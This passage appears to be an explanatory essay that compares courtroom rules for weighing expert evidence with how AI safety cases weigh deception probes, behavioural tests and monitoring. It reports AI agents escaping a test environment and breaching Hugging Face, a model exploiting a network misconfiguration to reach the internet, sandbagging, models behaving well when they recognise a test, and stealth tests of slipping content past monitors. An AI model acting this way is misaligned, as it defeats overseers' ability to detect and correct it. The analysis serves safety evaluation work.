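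Justice Stevens objected to this in a partial dissent (reproduced on FindLaw with the majority opinion). He agreed that each study was unpersuasive by itself, but thought an expert could reasonably combine the Italian and Monsanto factory studies with others and infer that PCBs promote lung cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency assessed risks this way, though with a different threshold of proof, and so did the companies' own experts. Stevens also doubted that the Court had seen enough to judge. Joiner's experts had relied on studies by at least 13 researchers. The trial judge had discussed six of these studies, and the record contained only one.

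The majority in *Joiner* held that the trial judge could find the studies insufficient "whether individually or in combination", so it did not require each study to prove the case alone. Some courts have nevertheless used *Joiner* to justify assessing each study separately, which Berger, in the Federal Judicial Center manual, called "slicing-and-dicing". She cited an article on the case by the philosopher Susan Haack, which discusses the discovery that DNA is a double helix. The studies behind that discovery compelled the conclusion only when taken together.

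Haack's example is a good argument against requiring every study to prove the conclusion by itself. It is a weaker argument that Joiner's experts should have been allowed to testify, because the judge also doubted whether some of their studies, such as the injections of infant mice, were relevant to Joiner's cancer.

### Five lines of evidence about benzene

A federal appeals court, the First Circuit, later took Stevens's side of the argument in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc* (2011). Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, said he had worked with products containing benzene since 1973. In 2004 doctors diagnosed him with acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), a rare subtype of acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). The trial judge excluded his toxicologist, Martyn Smith, who had concluded that benzene can cause APL. Chief Judge Lynch, writing for the First Circuit, reversed that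 ruling.

APL is so rare that direct proof was almost impossible to get. About 3.5 people in 100,000 develop AML each year, and 5 to 10 percent of them have APL, so researchers following 100,000 people would expect to see one case every three to six years. Smith estimated that a conclusive study would need hundreds of thousands of highly exposed workers. He relied instead on five lines of evidence:

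- Nearly all experts and government agencies accept that benzene causes AML as a class.
- All subtypes of AML, including APL, probably originate in the same kind of stem cell.
- The substances that the body makes from benzene damage chromosomes in those stem cells.
- Two of these substances inhibit an enzyme called topoisomerase II, and some chemotherapy drugs that inhibit it cause APL.
- In a few studies, researchers had found more APL than expected among exposed workers.

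Lynch held that the trial judge had wrongly treated these lines of evidence "atomistically", as if each had to establish causation alone. Smith had used each to support a smaller conclusion, then looked for the explanation that best accounted for them all. Lynch quoted an earlier Supreme Court statement that pieces of evidence "insufficient in themselves to prove a point, may in cumulation prove it".

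Her court later corrected the opinion. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *Errata Sheet* added that the increase among exposed workers was not statistically significant. It also replaced a statement that benzene causes the chromosomal damage characteristic of APL with a weaker one about general types of cellular damage. So two of the five pieces of evidence were weaker than the original opinion had implied.

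The five lines also depend on one another. The fact that benzene causes AML in general supports Smith's conclusion about APL only if the two diseases have a common origin. The trial judge noted recent research suggesting that APL might start in a more mature cell. If so, the second line is wrong, and the first and third are much weaker. Smith replied that the key paper used mice in a highly artificial system and did not show that the disease starts only in mature cells. The enzyme evidence and the worker studies depend less on a common origin. So Smith had several lines of support for his opinion, but probably fewer than five independent ones.

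### When unreliable evidence stays unreliable

Other courts have resisted this kind of reasoning. In *Hollander v. Sandoz* (2002), which Berger cites, the Tenth Circuit said that combining categories of evidence a judge had found unreliable could not produce a reliable theory. The Fifth Circuit had earlier rejected "weight of the evidence" testimony in *Allen v. Pennsylvania Engineering* (1996), partly because the regulators who use the method require less proof than courts do. Lynch distinguished *Allen* because large studies of workers in that case had pointed against the experts' conclusion.

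*WOE-fully Inadequate Methodology*, a Schachtman Law blog post critical of *Milward*, argues that Lynch's panel turned Stevens's "mischaracterization" of scientific method into a legal standard. The critics have a point, because an expert who weighs everything "in my mind" may be hard to check. In the *Zoloft* litigation (2017), described in the National Academies guide, the Third Circuit addressed this problem without banning the method. The court accepted that weighing a body of evidence is generally reliable, but upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude an expert because he had not reliably applied the statistical techniques his analysis depended on.

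In *Milward*, Lynch quoted an older ruling that a weak factual basis affects only the weight of an expert's opinion, a view the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to correct. Her decision does not depend on that view, though, because she also found that Smith's opinion had a reliable foundation.

The Tenth Circuit's statement seems to conflict with a Supreme Court statement that Lynch quoted, that evidence "unreliable in isolation" may become quite probative when other evidence corroborates it. Both can be true, because people call evidence unreliable for different reasons. Ten results that each have a likelihood ratio of 1 still have a combined ratio of 1. A result with a ratio of 1.5 is weak, but ten independent ones have a combined ratio of about 58, which would raise a probability of 10 percent to about 86 percent. A gatekeeper should therefore require each item to have some bearing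 on the claim, but not to prove it.

Whether the pieces of evidence are independent matters as much as how many there are. Suppose researchers expect ten lung cancer deaths at each of two factories and count 15 at each. The relative risk at each factory is 1.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.84 to 2.5, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Together the factories had 30 deaths where the researchers expected 20, and the interval narrows to about 1.01 to 2.1, which just excludes 1.

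If chance is the only problem, combining the data from both factories helps. But if the workers at both smoked more than the general population, the deaths may be due to smoking rather than the chemical, and combining the data just makes the misleading estimate look more precise.

### Two silent methods

The same issue arises when a second test of an AI model also flags nothing. Suppose a developer uses two methods, each with a 60 percent chance of working on this model, and a working method always flags a deceptive model. If either method alone flags nothing, the probability of deception falls from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent, as the previous section showed.

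Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are deceptive and 900 are honest. If the methods fail for unrelated reasons, both fail on 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of the deceptive models. That leaves 16 deceptive models among 916 that neither method flags, so the probability of deception falls to about 1.7 percent. (False alarms don't change this, because they remove the same share of honest and deceptive models.)

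If both methods fail when the same assumption is false, they miss the same 40 deceptive models. The probability of deception is then 40/940, or about 4.3 percent, so the second method adds no evidence.

In general, the likelihood ratio for two silent results is 0.4 × c, where c is the chance that the second method fails if the first has failed. This chance is 0.4 if the failures are independent and 1 if the methods always fail together. A developer cannot find c by testing each method separately.

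Real methods probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In the third column of the table, there is a 10 percent chance that an assumption shared by all the methods is false, in which case they all fail. If the assumption is true, each method still has a one in three chance of failing independently of the others, so its overall chance of working remains 60 percent.

| Number of silent methods | Probability of deception if failures are independent | With a 10% chance of a shared failure | If all failures are shared |
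|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 1.1% | 4.3% |

Six independent methods would together meet the 0.1 percent target, even if each is only a little more likely than not to work. A regulator who rejected each method for not meeting the target on its own would miss a strong case. But if there is a 10 percent chance of a shared failure, no number of methods can bring the probability below about 1.1 percent. To reach 0.1 percent, the developer would have to show that this chance is below about 1 in 111. That is the same requirement a single perfect detector had to meet, but it now applies to the assumption behind all the methods.

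Agreement between two alarms is much more informative than agreement between two silent methods, because broken methods are usually silent. If each method has an independent 1 percent false positive rate, alarms from both raise the probability of deception from 10 percent to about 99.8 percent. Similarly, two witnesses who separately report the same licence plate are very unlikely to have both guessed it.

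### What the methods may have in common

Methods that look different can still share an assumption:

| Shared assumption | How it could be false | What could fail together |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples resemble the deception that matters | The model lies in a way that none of the examples cover | Probes trained on the same examples |
| The test scenarios would bring out deception | The model has a reason to deceive only in other situations | Probes, audits and behavioural tests that use the same scenarios |
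| The model does not recognise that it is being tested | It recognises the test and behaves well until release | Most methods that examine its behaviour during tests |
| Researchers have correctly labelled the lies | Some of the "lies" are role-play or sincere mistakes | Every method whose error rate comes from those labels |
| The software is correct | An error sets the threshold in the wrong place | Methods that reuse the same code |

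There is already evidence that different probes can fail in the same way. Nearly all of the eight earlier probes failed von Klinski's test with brackets, so a reviewer who treated them as eight independent pieces of evidence would have counted much the same mistake several times.

Behavioural tests avoid some of the assumptions behind probes, because checking a model's statements against the facts does not require knowing how lying appears in its activations. But if both methods use the same conversations and the model is honest in all of them, there is no deception for either to find. The model might be honest there only because it suspects it is being tested. A probe trained to detect whether a model recognises a test might help, but there would need to be separate evidence that this probe works.

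Two methods can also share a gap in their validation. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, kept only lies that showed in the chain of thought with their hidden-goal models. If a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor both did well on such lies, that would not show that either could catch other lies.

Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude redundant evidence, even if it is relevant, when the risk of "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence" substantially outweighs its value. If three probes in a safety case depend on the same doubtful assumption and have few other ways to fail, a reviewer can instead admit all of them and give them together little more weight than one.

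### How a developer could show independence

The most direct way to test whether two methods' failures are related is to run both on the same deceptive models and count how often both fail. If each method misses 40 models out of 100 and the failures are unrelated, both would miss about 16. If both miss nearly the same 40, the second method is almost useless as a check on the first. A reviewer needs to know how many models both methods miss, and can't work that out if the developer reports only that each method catches 60 percent.

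The 100 models should deceive in different ways. Testing 100 copies of one deceptive model could show that both methods catch it, but not whether they would fail together on a model that deceives differently. The sample must also be large enough. Even with 100 varied models, a joint failure rate of 16 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 24 percent. A collection such as Liars' Bench, with seven datasets, would leave much more uncertainty.

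Developers can also break an assumption on purpose. They could train a deceptive model to evade the first probe and see whether the second still catches it, or give the model obvious clues that it is being tested and see which methods stop working. If two methods fail together, the reviewer has found a dependence between them that their separate accuracy figures would not have shown.

Using different teams, training data and scenarios makes independence more plausible, but two teams may still download the same dataset. Using methods that can go wrong in different ways helps more. In the benzene case, some unnoticed difference between the exposed workers and other people could have distorted the worker studies, but it could not have changed how an enzyme behaved in a test tube. A developer could list the assumptions behind each method and explain which results would still hold if one of those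 assumptions proved false.

If researchers planted all the deception in these tests, two methods might fail independently on the planted lies and still both miss lies that a model develops by itself. Developers could reduce this doubt by also counting how often both methods miss falsehoods that nobody planted, such as the politically sensitive ones that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied in Chinese models.

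## How is interpretability evidence weighed in a safety case?

A developer with several results, some of them independent, still needs a safety case, which is a document showing how those results lead to a conclusion about the model. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI models. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible and asked instead for "a clear and checkable argument", ideally one showing that the probability of a catastrophe is below some limit. It also expected a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. A reviewer needs some way to find the weakest step in a document that long.

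### From a measurement to a claim about the model

One common layout for a safety case is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The developer draws a diagram with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. An argument between each claim and the ones below it explains why the narrower claims are enough to support the broader one.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim rests on two others, that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. These two are enough only if every cyber risk is either conventional or novel, and CAE requires the developer to justify that assumption explicitly.

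Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method adds procedures for challenging such a diagram. The goal is to justify the conclusion well enough that no credible remaining doubt could change it.

In the method's diagram, a developer may not attach a test result directly to the claim it is meant to support. The result establishes only what someone measured, so a separate argument has to explain why that measurement supports the claim.

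In the running example, the log of probe scores shows that no score on the test transcripts exceeded the threshold. The developer wants to conclude from this that the transcripts contain no deception, and then that the model does not deceive its operators in ordinary use. For the first conclusion, the developer has to show that deception would have produced a score above the threshold. The second also requires showing that a model inclined to deceive would have done so in these tests.

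### The defeaters of a silent probe

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step or a piece of evidence in the safety case. Some defeaters rebut a claim by giving a reason to think it false. For example, a transcript in which the model plainly lies would rebut the claim that the transcripts contain no deception. Others undercut a claim by showing that the evidence does not support it, although the claim may still be true. Most doubts about a probe that flags no deception are of this second kind.

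| Step in the argument | Defeater | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| No score exceeded the threshold | A coding error put the threshold in the wrong place, or some transcripts are missing | An outsider reruns the code on the complete log |
| So the transcripts contain no deception | The probe detects disobedience to instructions, which accompanied lying in its training data | Tests that separate disobedience from lying |
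| | The probe catches lies that researchers requested but misses lies the model has its own reason to tell | Tests on falsehoods that nobody requested |
| | The model learned during training to lie in ways that the probe misses | Tests on models that researchers have trained to evade the probe |
| So the model does not deceive its operators in ordinary use | The model had no reason to deceive anyone in these scenarios | Tests in a wider range of roles, with more at stake |
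| | The model recognised the test and behaved well | Tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary use |
| | The developer retrained the model or gave it new tools afterwards | A new test of the released version |

The number of defeaters is a poor guide to how serious they are. The last one in the table may take a day to resolve. The one about unrequested lies may be impossible to resolve at present, because researchers have few examples they can confidently label. Yet resolving the other six would add little support for the conclusion if the probe cannot detect the lies this model would tell.

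A developer who cannot answer a defeater can narrow the claim. The doubt about unrequested lies does not undermine the claim that "the probe would catch most lies resembling those in its test set", though this claim is much less useful. The developer can also leave the defeater in the safety case as a residual doubt. Listing it under "limitations" is not enough, because Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the risk from that doubt, and someone with the authority to accept the risk must do so knowingly.

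Safety cases have an advantage over trials because they can keep rejected evidence on record, while a jury never learns about testimony the judge excluded. A reviewer who rejects a probe result can leave it in the diagram with the defeater marked beside it, so later readers know what the developer tried and why it failed.

### How quickly small doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also tried to quantify confidence. They took a small fragment of the cyber argument, with seven components that all had to hold, and calculated that someone must be 99.3 percent sure of each component to be 95 percent sure of the whole fragment.

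They combined the seven probabilities in two ways. Multiplying them, at 0.993 each, gives about 0.95. Adding up the doubts, at 0.7 percent each, gives a total doubt of about 5 percent. Adding is more cautious because it assumes that the doubts never overlap, so the combined doubt can't exceed that total, however the doubts are related.

The methods' results differ more when the doubts are large. Suppose a reviewer of the silent probe is 99 percent sure of the log, 60 percent sure that the probe would have caught this model's lies, and 70 percent sure that the tests would have brought them out. Multiplying these figures gives 42 percent confidence in the argument. Adding the doubts gives 71 percent doubt, or 29 percent confidence.

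Barrett, Fox and colleagues define confidence as the probability that the argument adequately supports its main claim, so neither figure is the probability that the model is honest. A claim can be true even if the argument for it fails. A reviewer who thought the model 90 percent likely to be honest before reading a weak safety case has no reason to drop to 42 percent afterward, though the case also gives them little reason to go above 90.

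The team thought reaching 99.3 percent on each component would be very challenging, especially for judgements about the future, and they expected a complete safety case to be harder than a fragment. They noted that a developer might do better by supporting one claim with several different arguments. This is also a reason to use independent methods.

They also used language models instead of the usual panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, so that others could reproduce the estimates. This addresses only part of the problem, because reproducible estimates can still be consistently too high or too low.

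Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides how much confidence is enough.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. The developer therefore avoids the harder task of showing that the model has good intentions. A deception probe fits more naturally into an argument that the model can be trusted, which requires showing that its intentions are good.

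DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge. It then claimed that the model being assessed lacked at least one of these abilities. It supported the second claim with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, all of which measure the model's behavior.

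DeepMind described such models as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, but also listed many reasons to doubt this. The model might act too fast for human overseers or have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that humans can't understand. Economic pressure might lead a company to oversee AI agents less closely than employees. The tests might be too hard or too specific, so failing them would reveal little about real sabotage. The human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. The model might also have been sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). DeepMind still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, and limited the case to immediate successors within four months.

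It is unclear how much DeepMind relied on this argument when it released the model. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but DeepMind's framework for managing severe risks describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

### What the outside reviewers concluded

Six people outside DeepMind then examined the safety case, each for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the review. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

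The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's tendency to seek confirmation. They also judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, which DeepMind may not have intended it to meet. Bloomfield is one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, so using it as the standard was not a neutral choice. Some of the complaints are that DeepMind did not follow the rules of CAE, but the reviewers' assessment of the evidence doesn't depend on the notation.

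They asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but they expressed it in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They assessed each group of tests on proxy validity (whether the tests measure the ability in question), benchmark performance (whether the model really did badly on them), and transfer (whether the model would also lack the ability in deployment).

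| Dimension | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Benchmark performance | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Transfer | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

Overall, the reviewers found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness, with only weak confirmation of the claim that matters to a decision.

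Two of the stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, remove the traces and escape detection. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. A very stealthy model that was trying to succeed should have done better on both. Failure on a third test was less informative, because a model could also fail it through poor planning.

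A fourth test measured whether models could push people towards bad decisions without their noticing. The models succeeded 35 to 56 percent of the time. The reviewers thought this test mostly measured persuasion, and at one point they counted it as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

The eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three separate tests, because nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it lacks persistence or handles tools badly, even if it understands its situation well.

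The reviewers gave three reasons for not publishing numerical scores. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and more exact arithmetic would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would transfer to deployment. The two reviewers who did the weighing found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they admitted that its outputs "were not directly useful".

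Their caution is reasonable, but verbal grades are vague. A decision-maker cannot tell whether "weak confirmation" means a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for the danger, which would lower a 10 percent risk to about 9 percent, or 0.5, which would lower it to about 5 percent. A range of ratios, as Lund and Iyer recommend for forensic evidence, would have shown how strong the evidence might be without implying false precision.

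### The claim above the evidence

DeepMind's conclusion assumes that severe harm requires both abilities. If it does not, even excellent test results would not have supported the conclusion. DeepMind based this assumption largely on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting the claim.

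They offered two counter-examples in which one bad change got through the ordinary controls without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

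DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, which makes it a poor example by their own definition. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were also both accidents, while DeepMind's reasoning was about deliberate and covert harm. But the main claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this broad wording on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. The CrowdStrike failure is good evidence against that assumption.

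DeepMind could fix this by restricting the main claim to scheming, as the reviewers recommended. The premise would still need support, because a schemer might disguise sabotage as a mistake like CrowdStrike's.

A safety case built on interpretability can fail at the same point. If a developer argues that a model cannot cause severe harm without deceiving someone, even a perfect deception probe cannot show whether the model could cause harm openly or by mistake. The reviewers also describe how a multi-step system can combine individually harmless actions into a harmful sequence; a probe might correctly classify each step as honest.

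### Behaviour and internal capability

The reviewers' objection most relevant to interpretability is that DeepMind's tests observed behaviour, while its claim was about dangerous capabilities inside the model. A model that fails to edit the configuration file may not have understood its situation, or it may have understood and chosen not to act. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations because both predict the same failure.

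This is the sandbagging defeater that DeepMind had itself identified, and it applies to both the stealth tests and the situational-awareness tests. DeepMind needed only one of the two abilities to be absent, but a model that deliberately failed both sets of tests would remove that safety margin. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not used interpretability methods to examine the model's internal states, or techniques to draw out hidden abilities.

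They also argued that behavioural tests alone could never provide enough assurance for a system this dangerous. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and a model stealthy enough to be dangerous could evade the tests meant to detect stealth.

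Interpretability could help distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that is holding back. Suppose researchers had a probe for whether a model has noticed that a configuration file is blocking its task. If the probe fired on many of the failed runs, it would be much less likely that the model failed because it did not understand. One such result could remove most of the value of the behavioural tests.

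If the probe did not fire, the reviewer still would not know whether the thing it was meant to detect was absent or the probe had missed it. Interpretability can therefore add a defeater to a safety case more easily than it can remove one.

Researchers could test the probe on a model trained to hide an ability and on another that never had it. If the probe distinguished the two across many abilities and training methods, a negative result on a new model would be stronger evidence that it isn't hiding an ability. Results from planted flaws might still not carry over, since a model that began sandbagging without being trained to might represent its situation differently. Researchers could also use tests that require no access to activations, such as briefly training the model on the task to see whether the ability appears suspiciously fast.

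The review identifies a gap that behavioural tests leave open, but it does not establish that interpretability would have made DeepMind's case convincing. A probe would have to pass its own tests before anyone could use it to fill that gap. DeepMind used no interpretability evidence, and its conclusion depends on the behavioural tests and on the comparison with human employees.

The reviewers also worried about how long such a conclusion stays valid. Models that understand their circumstances and can plan are more useful, so developers are steadily building the abilities whose absence DeepMind relied on. The reviewers wanted a safety case to state what would invalidate it, such as a new version of the model, a jump in measured ability or a wider deployment. A probe's validation also stops being valid when the developer trains the model further.

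### Activation probes in OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI instead uses activation probes to monitor models while they work. It expanded its monitoring after a group of its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers now inspect the model's activations at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

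A probe in this position needs to meet a lower standard of proof because it only has to select activity that deserves a closer look, not show that a model is honest. False alarms also matter less. If a probe wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless activity and the investigators dismiss 99 of every 100 false alarms, only 0.05 percent of harmless activity reaches a person. OpenAI can therefore set a low threshold and avoid the steep drop in detection that AgentDecept's probe showed at a strict one.

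Investigators who see only the cases the probes pass on cannot catch violations the probes miss. If the probes catch 90 percent of serious violations and the investigators recognise 90 percent of those, together they catch 81 percent. Perfect investigators would raise this only to 90 percent.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the record of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the system could have given staff time to act. But OpenAI built it in response to that incident, so the replay does not measure how well the system would detect an unfamiliar one.

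A real event in September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is a single success, and it doesn't show how much the probes contributed, because the later layers examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and a model that connects to the internet leaves traces in both.

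### What OpenAI's safety cases would lose without probes

On September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

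The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set in advance the levels of recognition that would block further progress. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the developer would decide beforehand how strong a defeater has to be to stop the run, which makes it harder to explain the defeater away afterwards. A developer could measure test recognition in the model's written reasoning or, given a validated probe, in its activations.

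OpenAI advised against giving automated graders access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to leave signs of misbehavior out of it. Training a model against a probe carries the same risk.

By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on security and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. The company believes frontier training should happen without live internet access. Several layers of protection are meant to ensure that no single failure leads to harm.

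Removing the activation probes from an argument of this form would weaken the claim about monitoring but not the claim about containment. The published tests do not show how much weaker the monitoring claim would be, because OpenAI tested the layers together. OpenAI could find out by replaying the Hugging Face record with the probes switched off. The probes would have added nothing in that incident if the alert still came at the same time, but would have accounted for most of the warning if it came a day later.

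OpenAI wrote that alignment becomes more important as models gain broader access, because a model that works on real systems cannot stay in a sealed environment. Once people start to use the model, its developer therefore has to claim more about what it would choose to do. If the main evidence for that claim were a probe that had detected nothing, the conclusion might not hold without it.

### Outside assessors with access to the models

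The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from published documents. As far as they knew, the closest precedents for their work were two reviews published in October 2025 and March 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Those reviews covered Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to give closer access to four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Depending on what each assessment needs, they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and details of the monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access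 as employees.

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI could investigate any problem the researchers find, but a report of no problems would raise the same doubts as a probe that detects nothing.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. This is far more effort than the DeepMind review received.

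Apollo could support the claims about training, testing and internal use with records and behaviour, without reading any activations. The claim about detectable reasoning may be different, because a monitor can read a model's plans only if the model writes them down. Otherwise, someone would need another way to detect them, possibly from the model's activations.

The other findings depend heavily on that claim, because a model whose subversion left no detectable trace would also have clean test results and records.

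## Does passing a screen make evidence look stronger than it is?

The people who approve a safety case will often not have screened its evidence themselves. If they know that someone else has admitted a probe result, they may trust it more than the screening justifies.

It is reasonable to trust a probe somewhat more after it passes a reliability screen. Suppose developers submit 100 probes, of which 50 work, and the screen passes 90 percent of the working probes and 30 percent of the broken ones. Then 45 working probes and 15 broken ones pass. Someone who knows only that a probe passed should raise their estimate of the probability that it works from 50 to 75 percent.

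Passing a screen can make evidence look stronger than it is if a decision-maker counts the same evidence twice. The gatekeeper may have admitted the probe only because it did well in a held-out test. A decision-maker who reads about that test might raise p, the probability that the probe works, to 75 percent. They might then raise it to 90 percent because the gatekeeper approved the probe, although the approval adds no information beyond the test. If a working probe flags every deceptive model, the absence of a flag would then seem to lower a 10 percent probability of deception to about 1.1 percent, when the correct figure is about 2.7 percent.

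### Jurors who assume that a judge has checked

Nick Schweitzer and Michael Saks of Arizona State University looked for this kind of excess trust in two mock-trial studies, *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2009). The participants were undergraduates, according to a blog post, *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?* (2009). The participants read about an expert's scientific testimony. The researchers varied the quality of the evidence, the expert's credibility and the judge's role in admitting the testimony.

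Participants were less critical of the same evidence, and more persuaded by it, when they saw it in a trial rather than outside a courtroom. Telling them that the judge had evaluated it made no difference. Schweitzer and Saks inferred that people already assume judges review evidence, so a judge who admits weak testimony gives it undeserved credibility.

That explanation is plausible, but the results also fit others. Participants may have trusted the evidence because trial witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination. The explicit statement would have made no difference if participants already assumed that the judge had checked the evidence, but the same is true if they did not care whether the judge had.

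Jurors who assume the judge has checked the evidence will sometimes be wrong. According to the National Academies guide, a federal judge need not make any findings under Rule 702 unless the other side objects. Some state courts do not follow *Daubert* at all. A juror usually cannot tell whether the judge examined a method closely or the opposing lawyer failed to object.

Later work does not settle the matter. *Limited not lazy* (Martire, Growns and colleagues, 2020) pooled data from seven studies, but only two of them varied what participants heard about admissibility, and in one of those two the admitted evidence also came from a more able expert. The other five varied different things, such as the reliability of the expert's field. The pooled result therefore cannot show the effect of the ruling alone.

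### Leaving out the word "expert"

Some federal appeals courts already guard against this problem by telling trial judges not to call a witness an expert in front of the jury, even though Rule 702 is about "expert" testimony. The National Academies guide cites a 1988 case in which the Eighth Circuit said that this might influence how jurors evaluate the witness, and a 2020 case in which the Sixth Circuit repeated its own warning against the practice. The American Bar Association advises lawyers not to ask judges to declare a witness an expert, because jurors may take the declaration as "a kind of judicial imprimatur". In their note to the 2000 amendment, the federal rulemakers also saw much to be said for keeping the word "expert" out of trials.

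The precaution takes almost no effort, but if Schweitzer and Saks are right, it probably achieves little, because jurors who already assume that the judge has approved the testimony will go on assuming it whatever the judge calls the witness. A judge could instead explain that admitting the testimony means only that the method is probably sound, and that the jury may still reject the conclusion. Schweitzer and Saks told participants that the judge had evaluated the evidence, but telling them this doesn't explain the limits of that evaluation.

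In a safety case, "validated probe" could mislead in the same way as "expert", because readers can't tell from the phrase what the probe was validated for.

### Brain scans as lie detectors

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity, and at least one company has sold it as a lie detector. It is more like a deception probe than the polygraph is, because it is used to look for signs of lying in the activity that produces the answer.

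McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), in *The influence of FMRI lie detection evidence on juror decision-making*, tested how 330 people responded to fMRI lie detection evidence. Jarrett (2011) reports in *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence* that the participants were students at Colorado State University. They read a two-page account of the trial of a man named Givens for killing his estranged wife and her lover. In one version, an expert testified that frontal areas of Givens's brain were more active when he denied the killings than when he answered other questions truthfully. In other versions, the lie detection evidence came from a polygraph or thermal imaging of the face, or there was none.

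Seventy-six percent of those who read about the brain scan considered Givens guilty, compared with 47 to 53 percent of those who read the other versions. But when the scan's validity was challenged in cross-examination, guilty verdicts fell to about the same level as in the version with no lie detection.

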